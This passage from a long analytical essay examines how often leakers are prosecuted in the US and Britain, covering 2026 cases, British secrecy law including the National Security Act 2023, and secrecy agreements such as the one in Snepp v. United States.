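The risk of being charged grows with repeated leaks. If each leak carried a 1% chance of a charge, independently of the others, a person who leaked once a month for two years would face a risk of about 21% (1 − 0.99^24). The actual risk could well be higher, because each new leak gives investigators another list of people with access to compare with the earlier ones.

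One person can also cause several referrals. The NSA made two on the day *The Guardian* published its first story from Edward Snowden's documents, and three after a single *Newsweek* article about the cyberattack on Iran. If each of the 18 prosecutions accounted for three referrals, they would cover 54 of the 649 referrals, or about 8%.

Charges can also come long after a case begins. Drake's case began under George W. Bush and led to an indictment under Obama, so some of the 334 referrals from 2017 to 2020 may yet produce charges.

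David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's media leak investigations until early 2018, told The Intercept that White House pressure had produced a surge in referrals, and that more of them were too weak to justify an investigation. Weak referrals lower the prosecution rate without reducing the chance that an actual leaker is charged.

Even without a charge, an investigation can damage a leaker's career and lead to large legal bills. In the 2005–2009 figures, the FBI identified a suspect for about 8% of referrals. That is still far below 30%, the level under which risk has little influence on behaviour, according to an estimate Tyler reports.

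### Whether officials want to catch leakers

The traditional explanation for the low rate is that leakers are hard to identify and prosecute. Many people may have read the secret, and reporters often assemble a story from several sources, none of whom disclosed all of it. Attorney General Janet Reno told the Senate in 2000 that her department had been unable to identify the people responsible in the vast majority of cases.

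Pozen argues that the government also has reasons not to pursue leakers very hard. By most accounts, senior officials leak more than anyone else. They do it to test a policy, outmanoeuvre a rival department or correct a story they dislike. The White House authorises some of these disclosures, which journalists call plants. Many others fall between authorised and unauthorised, and Pozen calls these "pleaks".

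Plants, or leaks the government has authorised, are useful because readers cannot be sure they were authorised. Unnamed officials who described the secret US drone programme, for example, could shape opinion about it without the government having to acknowledge the programme. If prosecutors charged every unauthorised leaker, readers could infer that any unpunished disclosure was official. Pozen therefore argues that the government tolerates some real leaks partly to disguise its plants.

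He supports this by listing steps the government could have taken but didn't. Journalists know who their sources are, but since 1970 the Justice Department's internal rules have made it a last resort to subpoena journalists (order them to testify or hand over records). President Reagan's plan for lie-detector tests and controls on press contacts collapsed within three weeks, after senior officials rebelled. In 2000 President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to disclose any classified information. By contrast, the department's public corruption unit helped convict more than 850 federal officials in 2009 alone, so the government can pursue its own employees when it wants to.

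Sagar, in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that tolerating real leaks does much to disguise information that officials plant in the press. Foreign intelligence services and experienced reporters can often recognise a plant by asking who benefits from it. Some plants may also be legal, because senior officials can claim the authority to declassify what they disclose. The low rate of prosecution is less puzzling when those plants are excluded.

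Sagar thinks the government is mostly constrained in pursuing leakers. Newspapers and civil liberties groups treat almost any enforcement as an attack on press freedom, and a public that distrusts official secrecy tends to support them. He compares the Justice Department to a guard dog that has stopped biting trespassers because its owner kicks it when it does. Lie-detector results are also unreliable, and if the government routinely subpoenaed American reporters, sources would go to publishers abroad, as Snowden did.

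The years since 2013 offer some support to both theories. In 2017 the CIA, under its new director Mike Pompeo, made 75 referrals, most of them from files it had opened in earlier years. The agency had evidently been choosing not to refer leaks it knew about, as Pozen's theory predicts. But although the Trump White House badly wanted prosecutions, only eight people were charged from 334 referrals (2.4%), compared with roughly ten cases from 315 referrals (3.2%) under Obama. The Trump figure may be missing some later charges, but a lack of political will does not seem to have been the only obstacle. Officials can choose how many leaks to refer, but whether a referral leads to a charge seems to depend more on the constraints that Sagar describes.

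Neither theory suggests that the risk is equal for everyone. Thompson identifies two patterns in the prosecutions before 2019: low-ranking officials were charged for conduct that senior officials got away with, and the leak or the leaker usually made the government look bad. He contrasts John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer and critic of the agency, with David Petraeus. Prosecutors charged Kiriakou under the Espionage Act but dropped those counts when he pleaded guilty under a different law to disclosing a covert officer's identity. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison. Petraeus revealed the names of covert officers to his biographer and was never charged under the Espionage Act. The more recent charges against Bolton fit only the second pattern, since he was a very senior official and a critic of the president.

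### Digital traces and the 2026 cases

Leakers have become easier to find. Paul Rosenzweig, a former federal prosecutor, told The Intercept that agency computers log who opens or prints a document, cameras track employees at work, and phones record where people have been. Agencies expanded this monitoring after the Manning and Snowden leaks. If the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, this monitoring should deter leaks more than longer prison sentences do.

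Four cases from 2026 show how leakers are now caught and whom prosecutors choose to charge. All four appear to be pending, so most of the details below are allegations.

**Aurelio Perez-Lugones**, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, appears to be the first person charged with leaking to the press in Trump's second term, according to the Tracker. In the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*, prosecutors allege that he searched for intelligence reports without authorisation and pasted screenshots of them into Word documents to hide what he was doing. He allegedly passed secrets to a reporter, widely identified as Hannah Natanson of *The Washington Post*, who contributed to at least five articles that used them.

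The first article appeared on 31 October 2025. Ten weeks later, on 8 January 2026, investigators watched Perez-Lugones print defence information in his cubicle and arrested him. They also found a document marked secret in a lunch box in his car. A prosecutor said Perez-Lugones had admitted mishandling classified information and was angry about "recent government activity", according to CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* (2026). He faces five counts of transmission and one of retention, and has pleaded not guilty, WMAR reports.

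The indictment identifies the articles that contained the secrets, which emptywheel (2026), a blog that follows national security cases, reports never having seen in a classified leak case. Agencies have usually worried that a prosecution would confirm a story, but here the government accepted that result.

**Courtney Williams** worked for a secretive Army unit until 2016 and later spoke to the journalist Seth Harp about sexual harassment and discrimination there. Harp named her as a source in a book and an article in 2025. Prosecutors say that some of her statements contained national defense information, and that she and Harp exchanged more than 180 messages and spent over ten hours on the phone. A magistrate judge ordered her to remain under house arrest until trial on four counts, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified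 details* (2026). Harp calls her a whistleblower and says she insisted that he quote her by name.

Her messages are unusually direct evidence about deterrence. In the Justice Department's *Former Army Employee and Top Secret Clearance Holder Arrested and Charged*, prosecutors quote her as writing, on the day of publication, that she was "probably going to jail for life". Asked how she knew about the legal danger, she replied that "they tell you everyday . . . 100 times a day". The maximum is ten years on each count. If the messages are genuine, she spoke despite knowing the law and overestimating the penalty. She also wrote that the amount of classified information in the published text worried her, so she may not have realised how much there was until she read it.

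Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, allegedly gave secrets to a romantic partner who ran a publication on Substack, a newsletter platform. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026 after a referral from the CIA. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), the partner had advertised on social media that she accepted leaks, and a fundraising article in September promoted reporting based on classified assessments. Such publicity makes leaks much easier to investigate. Prosecutors also say that Brinksman went far outside his duties to get the material, and access logs make unusual searches easy to spot.

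James Comey, the former FBI director, faces two Espionage Act counts over an alleged disclosure to *The New York Times* in 2016. Prosecutors charged him through a criminal information, a statement of charges that does not go through a grand jury (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*, 2026). They filed it on 5 October 2026, the last day of a ten-year deadline (The Dispute Index, *DOJ charges Comey over a 2016 disclosure; Comey says he is innocent*, 2026). This is the third criminal case against him (Deese, *James Comey charged in national defense information leak case*, 2026). Comey says he is innocent and calls the case an abuse, and his lawyers want it dismissed.

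The Comey case suggests that leakers cannot assume they are safe from prosecution once a story fades or a friendly administration takes no action, because two later presidents may have a say before the deadline for charges expires.

### Subpoenas to reporters

The Justice Department has also become more willing to seek reporters' records. In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, it issued 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets, nearly all concerning leaks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). His first administration issued nine subpoenas in four years. The Biden administration issued 13, but only one was for a leak investigation, which had begun under Trump.

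The department withdrew 11 of the 15 under pressure from judges:

- three to *Wall Street Journal* reporters and one to a *Washington Post* reporter, in March 2026, after coverage of the Iran war
- seven to *The New York Times* and its reporters, in July, after coverage of security concerns about an aircraft that Qatar had given to Trump.

At the July hearing, government lawyers also withdrew subpoenas for the phone records of two reporters' spouses and one reporter's mother, saying they had sought those records in error.

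A search can give the government a reporter's files before a judge has heard the objections. On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched Natanson's home and took her phone, her watch and two laptops. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she and the *Post* went to court to keep the authorities from searching the devices improperly, and a magistrate judge told the government not to review the material yet. According to emptywheel, investigators already had screenshots of Perez-Lugones sending her photographs of classified documents, so they did not need her devices to build a case against him. The search may pose a greater risk to other sources whose names might be on those devices.

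Private lawsuits can also pressure reporters. Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News journalist, began paying a contempt fine of $800 a day in July 2026 because she refused to identify her sources for reports from 2017.

### Whether prosecutions silence sources

Prosecutions involve only people whom the law failed to deter. Perez-Lugones allegedly told the reporter that he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. According to prosecutors, fear of detection led him to hide his tracks and pause, but he had already been leaking for months.

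Surveys of officials are little help in measuring deterrence. In a Harvard Kennedy School survey from the 1980s, which Pozen cites, the most common reasons senior officials gave for why it might be appropriate to leak were to counter false or misleading information, draw attention to an issue and build support. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., a US ambassador to Vietnam, called leaking "one of my weapons for doing this job". People who regard leaking as part of their work and rarely see a colleague punished for it have little reason to be afraid. But the survey predates the modern prosecutions and did not cover the junior staff who face most of the risk.

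Reporters say that their sources have become more afraid. After the Justice Department secretly obtained Associated Press phone records, the agency's chief executive, Gary Pruitt, said in 2013 that long-standing sources had grown nervous about talking, even on stories unrelated to national security. In 2014 Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union published interviews with 46 journalists, many of whom described sources as harder to reach and more anxious about surveillance. These accounts suggest that any deterrence extends to legal conversations that involve no secrets. They are credible and come from the people best placed to notice a change, but news organisations have an interest in reporting that sources are afraid, and a reporter who loses one source may not know whether the cause was prosecutions, surveillance or a change of job.

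The fall in referrals from 120 in 2017 to 55 in 2020 does not clearly show that the well-publicized campaign against leakers in those years deterred leaks. In 2017, 59% of the CIA's 75 referrals, about 44, came from files it had opened in earlier years. Without them the 2017 total would be about 76, lower than the 88 of 2018. Most of the old files dated from 2016, and counting those in 2016 would raise that year's total from 37 to 60 or more. On this rough adjustment, leaks that agencies cared about rose before Trump took office and kept rising in the first full year of the crackdown. Deterrence could explain the later fall, or the agencies may have lost interest as the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election ended.

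The drop from 55 referrals in 2013 to 18 in 2015 is just as ambiguous. It followed the first wave of Obama prosecutions, which may have deterred leakers. It also followed the outcry over the seizure of Associated Press phone records, after which Attorney General Eric Holder said the Justice Department would look for ways to have intelligence agencies handle more leaks internally, for example by withdrawing clearances.

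Leaks continued in 2026. The stories about the Iran war and the Qatari aircraft that led to subpoenas came after the heavily publicised arrest of Perez-Lugones and search of Natanson's home. A few well-publicised cases therefore cannot stop leaks to major newspapers, but it is unknown how many other officials decided not to call a reporter.

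## Britain's Official Secrets Acts and the National Security Act 2023

Thousands of people in Britain kept the codebreaking directed from Bletchley Park secret for almost thirty years. During the Second World War, this country estate north-west of London was the headquarters of the service that broke Germany's Enigma and other ciphers. About 9,000 people worked for the service at its peak. The British public learned of its success only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had organised the delivery of the decrypted messages to commanders, published *The Ultra Secret*.

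### What kept Bletchley Park quiet

Staff arriving at Bletchley Park signed a form acknowledging the Official Secrets Act 1911. The signature had no legal effect, because the Act applied to everyone in government service whether they signed or not. Green (2026) calls such signings theatre meant to concentrate the mind in *Is the National Security Act too vague?* Many veterans recall signing again when they left, according to the website Celebrating Bletchley Park, which gathers their recollections.

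The ceremony could be frightening. Betty Webb, who joined at 18, told Smith (2020), in *I wanted to do something more for the war effort*, that the officer behind the desk had a handgun beside him. Other veterans have recalled hearing that anyone who talked would be shot. The Act's maximum penalty was prison, up to two years for careless talk and up to 14 for deliberately helping an enemy. A separate wartime law, the Treachery Act 1940, carried the death penalty, but only for people who meant to help the enemy.

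No one appears to have been prosecuted for gossiping about Bletchley's work. Even John Cairncross, who passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union while he worked there, never stood trial for it, and the government did not prosecute Winterbotham either. The chance of punishment was close to zero, but staff at the time could not have known that.

Fear of the law explains only part of the silence. Most staff had little to give away. One veteran told the Bletchley Park museum that managers explained very little and none of the junior staff understood the whole picture. People also kept quiet at home, where no one could have caught them, and the threat of prosecution can hardly explain that. Oliver and Sheila Lawn met at Bletchley and later married, yet they kept the details of their work from each other and from their children long after the war, according to The National Archives'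 *The secret listeners*.

Many also stayed silent after 1974, when Winterbotham's book was on sale and he had not been jailed for it. Ruth Bourne, who operated codebreaking machines, says in The Jewish Chronicle's *Not even a Jewish mother could penetrate the secrecy* that the Act barred her from talking for 35 years. In fact, the Acts set no time limit. She adds that secrecy became a habit and that she sometimes withheld things she should have told.

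These accounts come mostly from people who are proud of having kept quiet, and anyone who gossiped has good reason not to mention it. Still, the accounts fit Tyler's finding about legitimate authority. Staff believed in the war, their colleagues kept quiet too, and few had anything to gain by talking. Signing the Act made the obligation feel solemn, which probably did more to keep them quiet than the penalties did. The Act did not stop Cairncross, who was loyal to another cause.

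After 1945 the government also protected the secret by steering early memoirs and official histories away from codebreaking. But British law could not silence foreigners who knew the story, and Gustave Bertrand, a retired French intelligence officer, published his account a year before Winterbotham.

Gordon Welchman suffered the harshest consequences for writing about Bletchley, and he suffered them in the United States. He had run the section that broke the Enigma messages of the German army and air force, and after the war he moved to America and worked on military communications. In 1982 he published *The Hut Six Story*, which explained how the codebreakers had broken the messages. The NSA objected. Welchman lost his security clearance, and with it his consulting work at MITRE, a defence research organisation, and officials forbade him to discuss the book or his wartime work. He died in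 1985 without being charged. Winterbotham had mainly described how commanders used the intelligence, while Welchman described methods, which agencies guard for much longer. Winterbotham was also long retired and had no clearance to lose.

### A law that covered all official information

Section 2 of the 1911 Act made it a crime for anyone in government service to pass on official information without authority, however trivial the information. Receiving it could also be a crime. Parliament passed the Act during a war scare over a German gunboat in Morocco. The bill went through its main Commons stages in under an hour, and no member discussed section 2, according to *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Bartlett and Everett, 2017). The 1889 Act had been much narrower, since it punished officials for a leak only if the disclosure was contrary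 to the public interest.

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, had to approve each prosecution under section 2, and in 1972 a committee under Lord Franks concluded that only his restraint saved the section from absurdity. The committee also found that people could not tell which actions carried a real risk of prosecution. This is a serious weakness in a deterrent, because an official who breaks a rule every week by chatting about work learns little from the rule about which secrets matter.

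Successive governments promised reform and failed to deliver it. The cases of two leakers in the Thatcher years ended very differently. Sarah Tisdall, a junior clerk in the Foreign Secretary's office, gave *The Guardian* two documents about the arrival of American cruise missiles in Britain. She pleaded guilty in 1984, and the judge sent her to prison for six months as an example to others.

Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, sent two documents to Tam Dalyell, an opposition member of Parliament, in July 1984. They were about the sinking of the *General Belgrano*, an Argentine cruiser, in the Falklands War. Ponting admitted sending them. But section 2 allowed an official to give information to anyone he had a duty to inform "in the interest of the State", and Ponting argued that this covered telling Parliament what ministers had withheld.

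The judge rejected this argument. He told the jury that the interests of the state meant the state's policies at the time, whatever Ponting thought they should have been, and that an honest belief in a duty to leak was no defence. Those directions left the jury almost no legal grounds to acquit, but it acquitted Ponting in February 1985.

Four of the eight prosecutions under section 2 between 1972 and 1980 had already ended in acquittal, according to figures the Attorney General gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1981). Ponting's acquittal did more damage to the section because the facts and the judge's ruling had both favoured the prosecution, so prosecutors could no longer count on a conviction even when a leaker confessed. By 1988, when the government published plans for a replacement, section 2 was widely accepted as unworkable.

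### The Official Secrets Act 1989

The Official Secrets Act 1989, which took effect in March 1990, ended criminal liability for disclosing most official information. It also dropped the wording about the interest of the state that Ponting had relied on. Members of both Houses proposed a public interest defence, but Parliament voted it down. The government argued that guilt should depend on the harm an act causes and that motive should matter only at sentencing.

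The Act protects six categories of information:

- security and intelligence
- defence
- international relations
- information that could help someone commit a crime
- confidences from foreign governments and international organisations
- material from phone-tapping and other special investigation powers.

Current and former intelligence staff commit a crime if they disclose, without authorisation, any information about security or intelligence that they learned through their job. Prosecutors need not prove that the disclosure did any damage, and the duty of secrecy lasts for life. The same rule binds outsiders whom a minister has formally notified. They include the members of Parliament who oversee the agencies (Intelligence and Security Committee, *Annual Report 2023–2025*, 2025).

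Other public servants, including civil servants, soldiers and police officers, commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging. The test for damage varies by category of information. For security and intelligence, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure damaged the agencies' work, or that disclosing that kind of information would be likely to damage it. The same test applies to government contractors, so it could cover an AI company's engineer who leaks protected information learned while working on a defence contract, but it would not cover a leak about the company's own commercial research.

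Journalists and other outsiders can also break the law by passing on what a public servant leaked to them. For the main categories of information, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure was damaging and that the outsider had reason to know it would be. Courts jailed journalists in 1916 and 1932 under the 1911 Act, but no prosecution of a journalist under official secrets law has succeeded for many years, according to a media-law textbook from Oxford University Press.

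The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten years on each count under section 793 of the US Espionage Act. British judges have usually imposed far less than the maximum.

### Where the 1989 Act holds and where it fails

In 1997, David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, gave the *Mail on Sunday* documents and information containing serious allegations against the secret services. He went to France, where a court refused to extradite him, but later returned to Britain to stand trial. Before the trial, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the 1989 Act contained no public interest defence. The US Espionage Act has none either, but the British judges also had to consider the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. They found no breach because the ban was not absolute, since an officer could ask for permission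 to disclose and challenge a refusal in court.

In November 2002 a jury convicted Shayler and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. The ruling depends heavily on the official routes being available in practice. Stella Rimington, a former head of MI5, called the absolute ban "unrealistic" and said there was not even a system for vetting the memoirs of former civil servants.

Katharine Gun's case looked at least as easy to prove. In early 2003, while working for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, she leaked an American email that asked for British help in spying on diplomats at the United Nations before the invasion of Iraq. She admitted the leak, and because she worked for an intelligence agency, prosecutors did not need to prove that it had caused damage.

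Gun's lawyers planned to argue necessity, a common-law defence for people who break the law to avoid an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Court of Appeal had accepted in Shayler's case that the defence could in principle apply to the 1989 Act, although Shayler could not use it. Gun said she had been trying to prevent deaths in the war. To support this, her lawyers asked for the Attorney General's confidential advice on whether the war was legal.

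In February 2004 the prosecution ended the case by offering no evidence. The Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service, reportedly said there was no prospect of conviction because prosecutors could not disprove necessity. The Attorney General refused to explain the decision in detail, even to Parliament. The government may also have wanted to avoid releasing the legal advice. It is unclear from the public record which reason mattered more.

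A prosecution can also fail on the damage test. Prosecutors charged Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office official, with leaking papers about secret CIA prisoner flights and the government's contacts with Muslim groups. They dropped the case in January 2008 because internal documents they had to disclose to the defence undermined their claim that the leaks were damaging.

The government can win a conviction for a leak without making the secret public. In 2007 a court convicted David Keogh, a civil servant, and Leo O'Connor, a researcher for a member of Parliament, over a leaked letter from Prime Minister Tony Blair's office. The judge kept the press and public out while the jury heard the letter's contents. The government has more trouble when a fair trial requires it to hand over other embarrassing papers, and a leaker cannot easily know in advance whether such papers exist.

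### How often prosecutors use the Acts

Parliamentary answers and the Franks report give partial counts of prosecutions for leaking. Hansard (1994) and Hansard (1997) record the figures for the 1990s.

| Period | Law | Prosecutions | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–71 | Section 2, 1911 Act | 23 | No breakdown |
| 1972–80 | Section 2, 1911 Act | 8 | 4 convictions, 4 acquittals |
| 1991 | 1989 Act | 2 | 2 convictions |
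| 1992 | 1989 Act | 1 | Sent for trial |
| 1995 | 1989 Act | 0 | None |

The first two rows both give a little under 0.9 prosecutions a year. Bartlett and Everett infer from another parliamentary answer, from 2004, that the figure was still below one a year, and they found no up-to-date official statistics. The number of prosecutions seems to have hardly changed after Parliament drastically narrowed the law in 1989, which suggests that the law's breadth was never the main limit. The need for the Attorney General's consent and the difficulty of proving a case without revealing more secrets are more likely limits.

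The United States, whose government is far larger than Britain's, has averaged about one and a half media-leak cases a year since 2009. Neither country's figure shows how likely a given leak is to lead to a case.

### The National Security Act 2023

The 1989 reform left the spying offence in section 1 of the 1911 Act in place. In December 2023, the National Security Act 2023 replaced the Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939. The 1989 Act is still in force, although Green describes all four Official Secrets Acts as gone. Britain therefore now has one statute for most leaks and another for disclosures that involve a foreign state.

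Section 1 of the new Act makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or has reason to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. There must also be a link to a foreign power. Protected information is anything to which access is restricted to protect the country's safety or interests, or to which a reasonable person would expect such restrictions. It does not have to be classified or belong to the government. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

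Section 2, which covers trade secrets, matters more to companies. The information must have actual or potential commercial value that would fall if it became generally known, and it must be the kind of information that people would be expected to keep secret. Anyone who obtains or discloses it without authority faces up to 14 years in prison if they know or ought to know that they lack authority and there is a link to a foreign power. Prosecutors do not have to prove a threat to national security. The US Economic Espionage Act has a similar offence.

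Both offences require what the Act calls the foreign power condition. A person meets it by acting for or on behalf of a foreign government and having reason to know it, or by intending to benefit one. The connection can be indirect, for example through a company that a foreign government uses as a front.

Suppose an engineer at a London AI laboratory copies the weights of an unreleased model. If the engineer sends them to a foreign intelligence officer, section 2 clearly applies, and section 1 may apply too if the model has military uses. If the engineer takes them to a private rival in California with no government involved, neither section applies, and the laboratory would have to rely mainly on civil law. Neither section covers a safety researcher who gives a newspaper evidence that the model is dangerous, unless the researcher is working for a foreign state or means to help one.

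Section 2 of the 2023 Act therefore fills a large gap in the 1989 Act, which does not protect ordinary company secrets. In a 2025 reply to Parliament about espionage by Iran, the UK Government warned that anyone who steals British information for commercial advantage could be prosecuted under the new Act. But the first convictions under the Act, which became public that year, concerned an arson attack on a London warehouse linked to Ukraine. They show that prosecutors will use the Act, but provide very little evidence about whether its penalties deter anyone from selling a trade secret.

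### Why the case against Cash and Berry collapsed

In one prominent case, prosecutors used the 1911 Act because the alleged offences took place before the 2023 Act was in force. In April 2024 they charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic. Dunton (2025) reports in *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds ‘shambolic’ processes in government* that prosecutors accused the men of passing sensitive information to a Chinese intelligence agent, and that both said they were innocent.

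An offence under that Act required information that could be useful to "an enemy", a word the Act did not define. A ruling from just before the First World War had extended the word to countries with which Britain might one day be at war. Prosecutors did not want to say that Britain might one day be at war with China, and planned instead to argue that China was an enemy because it threatened national security.

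On 31 May 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled on the same argument in the case of Orlin Roussev, who led a group of Bulgarians spying for Russia. The judges saw no reason why an enemy should not include a country that "represents a current threat" to the UK, in words quoted by Computer Weekly. The ruling helped prosecutors by accepting their theory, but they read it as also requiring them to prove that China was an active threat at the time of the alleged offences.

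Their witness on this point was Matthew Collins, the deputy national security adviser. His first statement said that China's intelligence services conducted large-scale espionage against Britain. In June 2024 prosecutors asked him to confirm that China had been an active threat to national security, and they expected no difficulty. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that two more statements described various threats, including one to Britain's economic security, without confirming this. It also records that Tom Little, the barrister leading the prosecution, met Collins on 14 August 2025 and asked him directly, and Collins said he would not call China an active threat to national security during that period.

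Little concluded that the prosecution could not continue after this answer. Prosecutors would have had to tell the defence about it, and he thought the judge would then stop the trial before it reached a jury. Prosecutors dropped the case in September, about 17 months after the charges.

Collins had said from the start that he could only give evidence in line with government policy at the time. Prosecutors thought they were asking him to state a fact, and nobody corrected the misunderstanding for more than a year.

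Emily Thornberry, a barrister and member of the committee, argued that prosecutors had misread the Roussev ruling. She said the Court of Appeal had given one example of an enemy, declined to define the word, and left the rest to a jury's common sense. Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, replied that juries still need evidence, and that the only witness on the point would not supply it. Parkinson's answer is strong if the prosecution had to rest on a threat to national security, as it had from the start, but Thornberry's point is that it did not have to. The committee said it was surprised that prosecutors thought the evidence too weak for a jury, but found no sign that ministers or officials had deliberately obstructed the case.

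The government blames the 1911 Act for the case not going to trial. Its reply in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts* says the Attorney General has "no doubt" that the case would have gone to trial under the 2023 Act. That Act applies only where a foreign power is involved, which China plainly is, and prosecutors no longer need to prove that the foreign power is an enemy.

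The committee warned against treating the collapse as a one-off. Under the 2023 Act, prosecutors may still need an official to testify that a named person belongs to a foreign intelligence service, and ministers may be reluctant to say so about a major trading partner. The government accepts that this risk remains and has promised guidance for its witnesses. If a conviction depends on such testimony, the chance of punishment will vary with diplomatic relations as well as the evidence.

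### The public interest defence that Britain has not adopted

The 2023 Act follows most of the espionage proposals in *Protection of official data*, a 2020 review by the Law Commission, the independent law reform body for England and Wales. The Commission told Parliament that the bill implemented those proposals "to a very significant degree". The Act adopts much less of what the review proposed on leaks.

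In 2017 the Law Commission provisionally opposed a public interest defence because it thought the problems outweighed the benefits. It also raised the possibility of sentences of up to 14 years for leaks. Journalists and campaigners protested. The Commission's final report instead recommended that anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including a journalist, should be found not guilty if the disclosure was in the public interest.

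The report also proposed an independent commissioner with legal powers to investigate concerns about wrongdoing. Public servants would normally have to take their concerns to the commissioner first. As the law firm Bindmans explains, they could use the defence only in rare cases where the commissioner's process would not be enough. The commissioner would decide how much of the findings to disclose.

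Other parts of the package would have made the law tougher. Instead of proving that a public servant's leak caused damage, prosecutors would have had to prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowing or believing that it would cause damage. This might have saved the prosecution of Pasquill, which failed on the question of damage, though the new defence might then have helped him. The Law Commission also asked Parliament to consider longer maximum sentences for the most serious leaks.

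Having a commissioner largely answers the main objection to Benkler's proposed US defence, because someone independent would review the insider's judgement before the secret became public. Shayler would probably have had to take his allegations to the commissioner first. Gun would have had a stronger case for going to the press, since she learned of the spying request only weeks before the invasion and an investigation might not have finished in time.

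A commissioner could also help to deter leaks. Someone who wants to expose wrongdoing but has no credible official route must either stay silent or go to a newspaper. A commissioner would give that person another option and so reduce the benefit of leaking, which longer prison sentences cannot do. This would work only if staff trusted the commissioner to act, and nobody has tested whether they would.

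The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg reported that the government firmly rejected the defence. He notes that the Law Commission had proposed its reforms partly because it could not be sure that the 1989 Act respected the right to free expression. Parliament then passed the 2023 Act without reforming the older statute. In July 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee complained in its *Iran Press Notice* (2025) that the government appeared to be "backtracking" on a commitment to reform the 1989 Act. In December the committee again listed the failure among its concerns in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025).

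For now, a British official who leaks evidence of wrongdoing cannot use the public interest as a defence, and has no statutory commissioner to approach. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects other British whistleblowers from retaliation, excludes disclosures relating to the security services. A jury can still acquit against the judge's directions, as Ponting's did, but officials cannot rely on that.

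## Secrecy agreements, from CIA authors to departing AI staff

Signing a secrecy agreement creates a legal duty, unlike signing the form given to Bletchley Park's recruits, who were already bound by the Official Secrets Act. The signer promises silence in return for something, such as a job, or severance pay if they sign when leaving. The promise can cover information that no statute protects, and it can last for life.

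Many severance agreements also contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism reveals no secret. Truth is a defence to a libel claim, but a true statement can still breach the clause.

### What the holder of a secret can win

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages equal to the loss the breach caused. This works badly for secrecy agreements, because a spy agency has no sales to lose and a company hurt by true criticism can rarely show how many customers left because of it.

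An injunction avoids the need to measure loss, but it is much less useful once the secret is out. A contract can also set a fixed sum for each breach, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Courts generally enforce the sum if it was a reasonable forecast of a loss that would be hard to measure, and refuse if it is a punishment. In some cases a court makes the speaker hand over the profits from the disclosure, even if the other side lost nothing.

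A company can cancel a former employee's equity without going to court, because it controls the register of shares. The former employee then has to sue to get the shares back. This makes cancellation a more certain and much faster penalty than damages.

### How Frank Snepp lost his profits

Frank Snepp was a CIA analyst in Saigon and one of the last Americans to leave the city in 1975. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, which accused the agency of botching the evacuation and abandoning Vietnamese who had worked for it. When he joined the CIA in 1968, he had promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He signed a second agreement when he left in 1976. As quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States*, it barred him from ever revealing, without written consent, classified information or anything about the CIA that the agency had not made public.

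Snepp did not submit the manuscript. The government sued him for breach of contract and, for the purposes of the case, did not claim that the book contained anything classified. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account, the trial judge found that Snepp had deliberately broken the agreement and had misled CIA officials into believing he would submit the book. The judge ordered him to submit future writing for review and imposed a constructive trust on the book's profits, meaning that the law treated Snepp as holding the money for the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

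An appeals court kept the injunction but removed the trust. Since the book disclosed no classified information, the court thought the government should get only token damages, unless a jury decided that Snepp's deceit deserved punitive ones.

In 1980 the Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three, in an unsigned opinion and without hearing argument. Snepp's lawyers had not briefed the issue, because the government had said it was satisfied with the appeals court's result. The majority reasoned that an author cannot judge what is safe to publish, since the agency may see a danger that he does not. It also worried that the government would have to reveal more secrets to win punitive damages from a jury, a problem that also discourages prosecutors from taking leak cases to trial. Taking Snepp's profits avoided this problem. The majority called the remedy "swift and sure" and said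 it would deter others.

Justice Stevens objected that Snepp had not profited from the breach. If he had submitted the book, the CIA would have had no right to cut unclassified material, so he would have published the same text and earned the same money. This is a good argument against calling the profits ill-gotten, but a weaker one against the majority's main concern that the agency had lost its chance to check the book before publication.

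The ruling established that such agreements do not violate the First Amendment, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Snepp v. United States (1980)*. An agency can therefore win without proving harm, a bad motive or even the disclosure of a secret, which makes the case much simpler than an Espionage Act prosecution.

### Prepublication review

Snepp evaded a system called prepublication review. Former intelligence officers, and many other officials who have held clearances, must submit books, articles and some speeches about their work for review before showing them to a publisher. Reviewers may remove classified information but are not supposed to remove criticism. An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, did so in the early 1970s, and his publisher eventually printed the book with 168 blank spaces in place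 of the deleted passages.

Five former officials later challenged the system, arguing that it was slow and vague and favored authors the agencies liked. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

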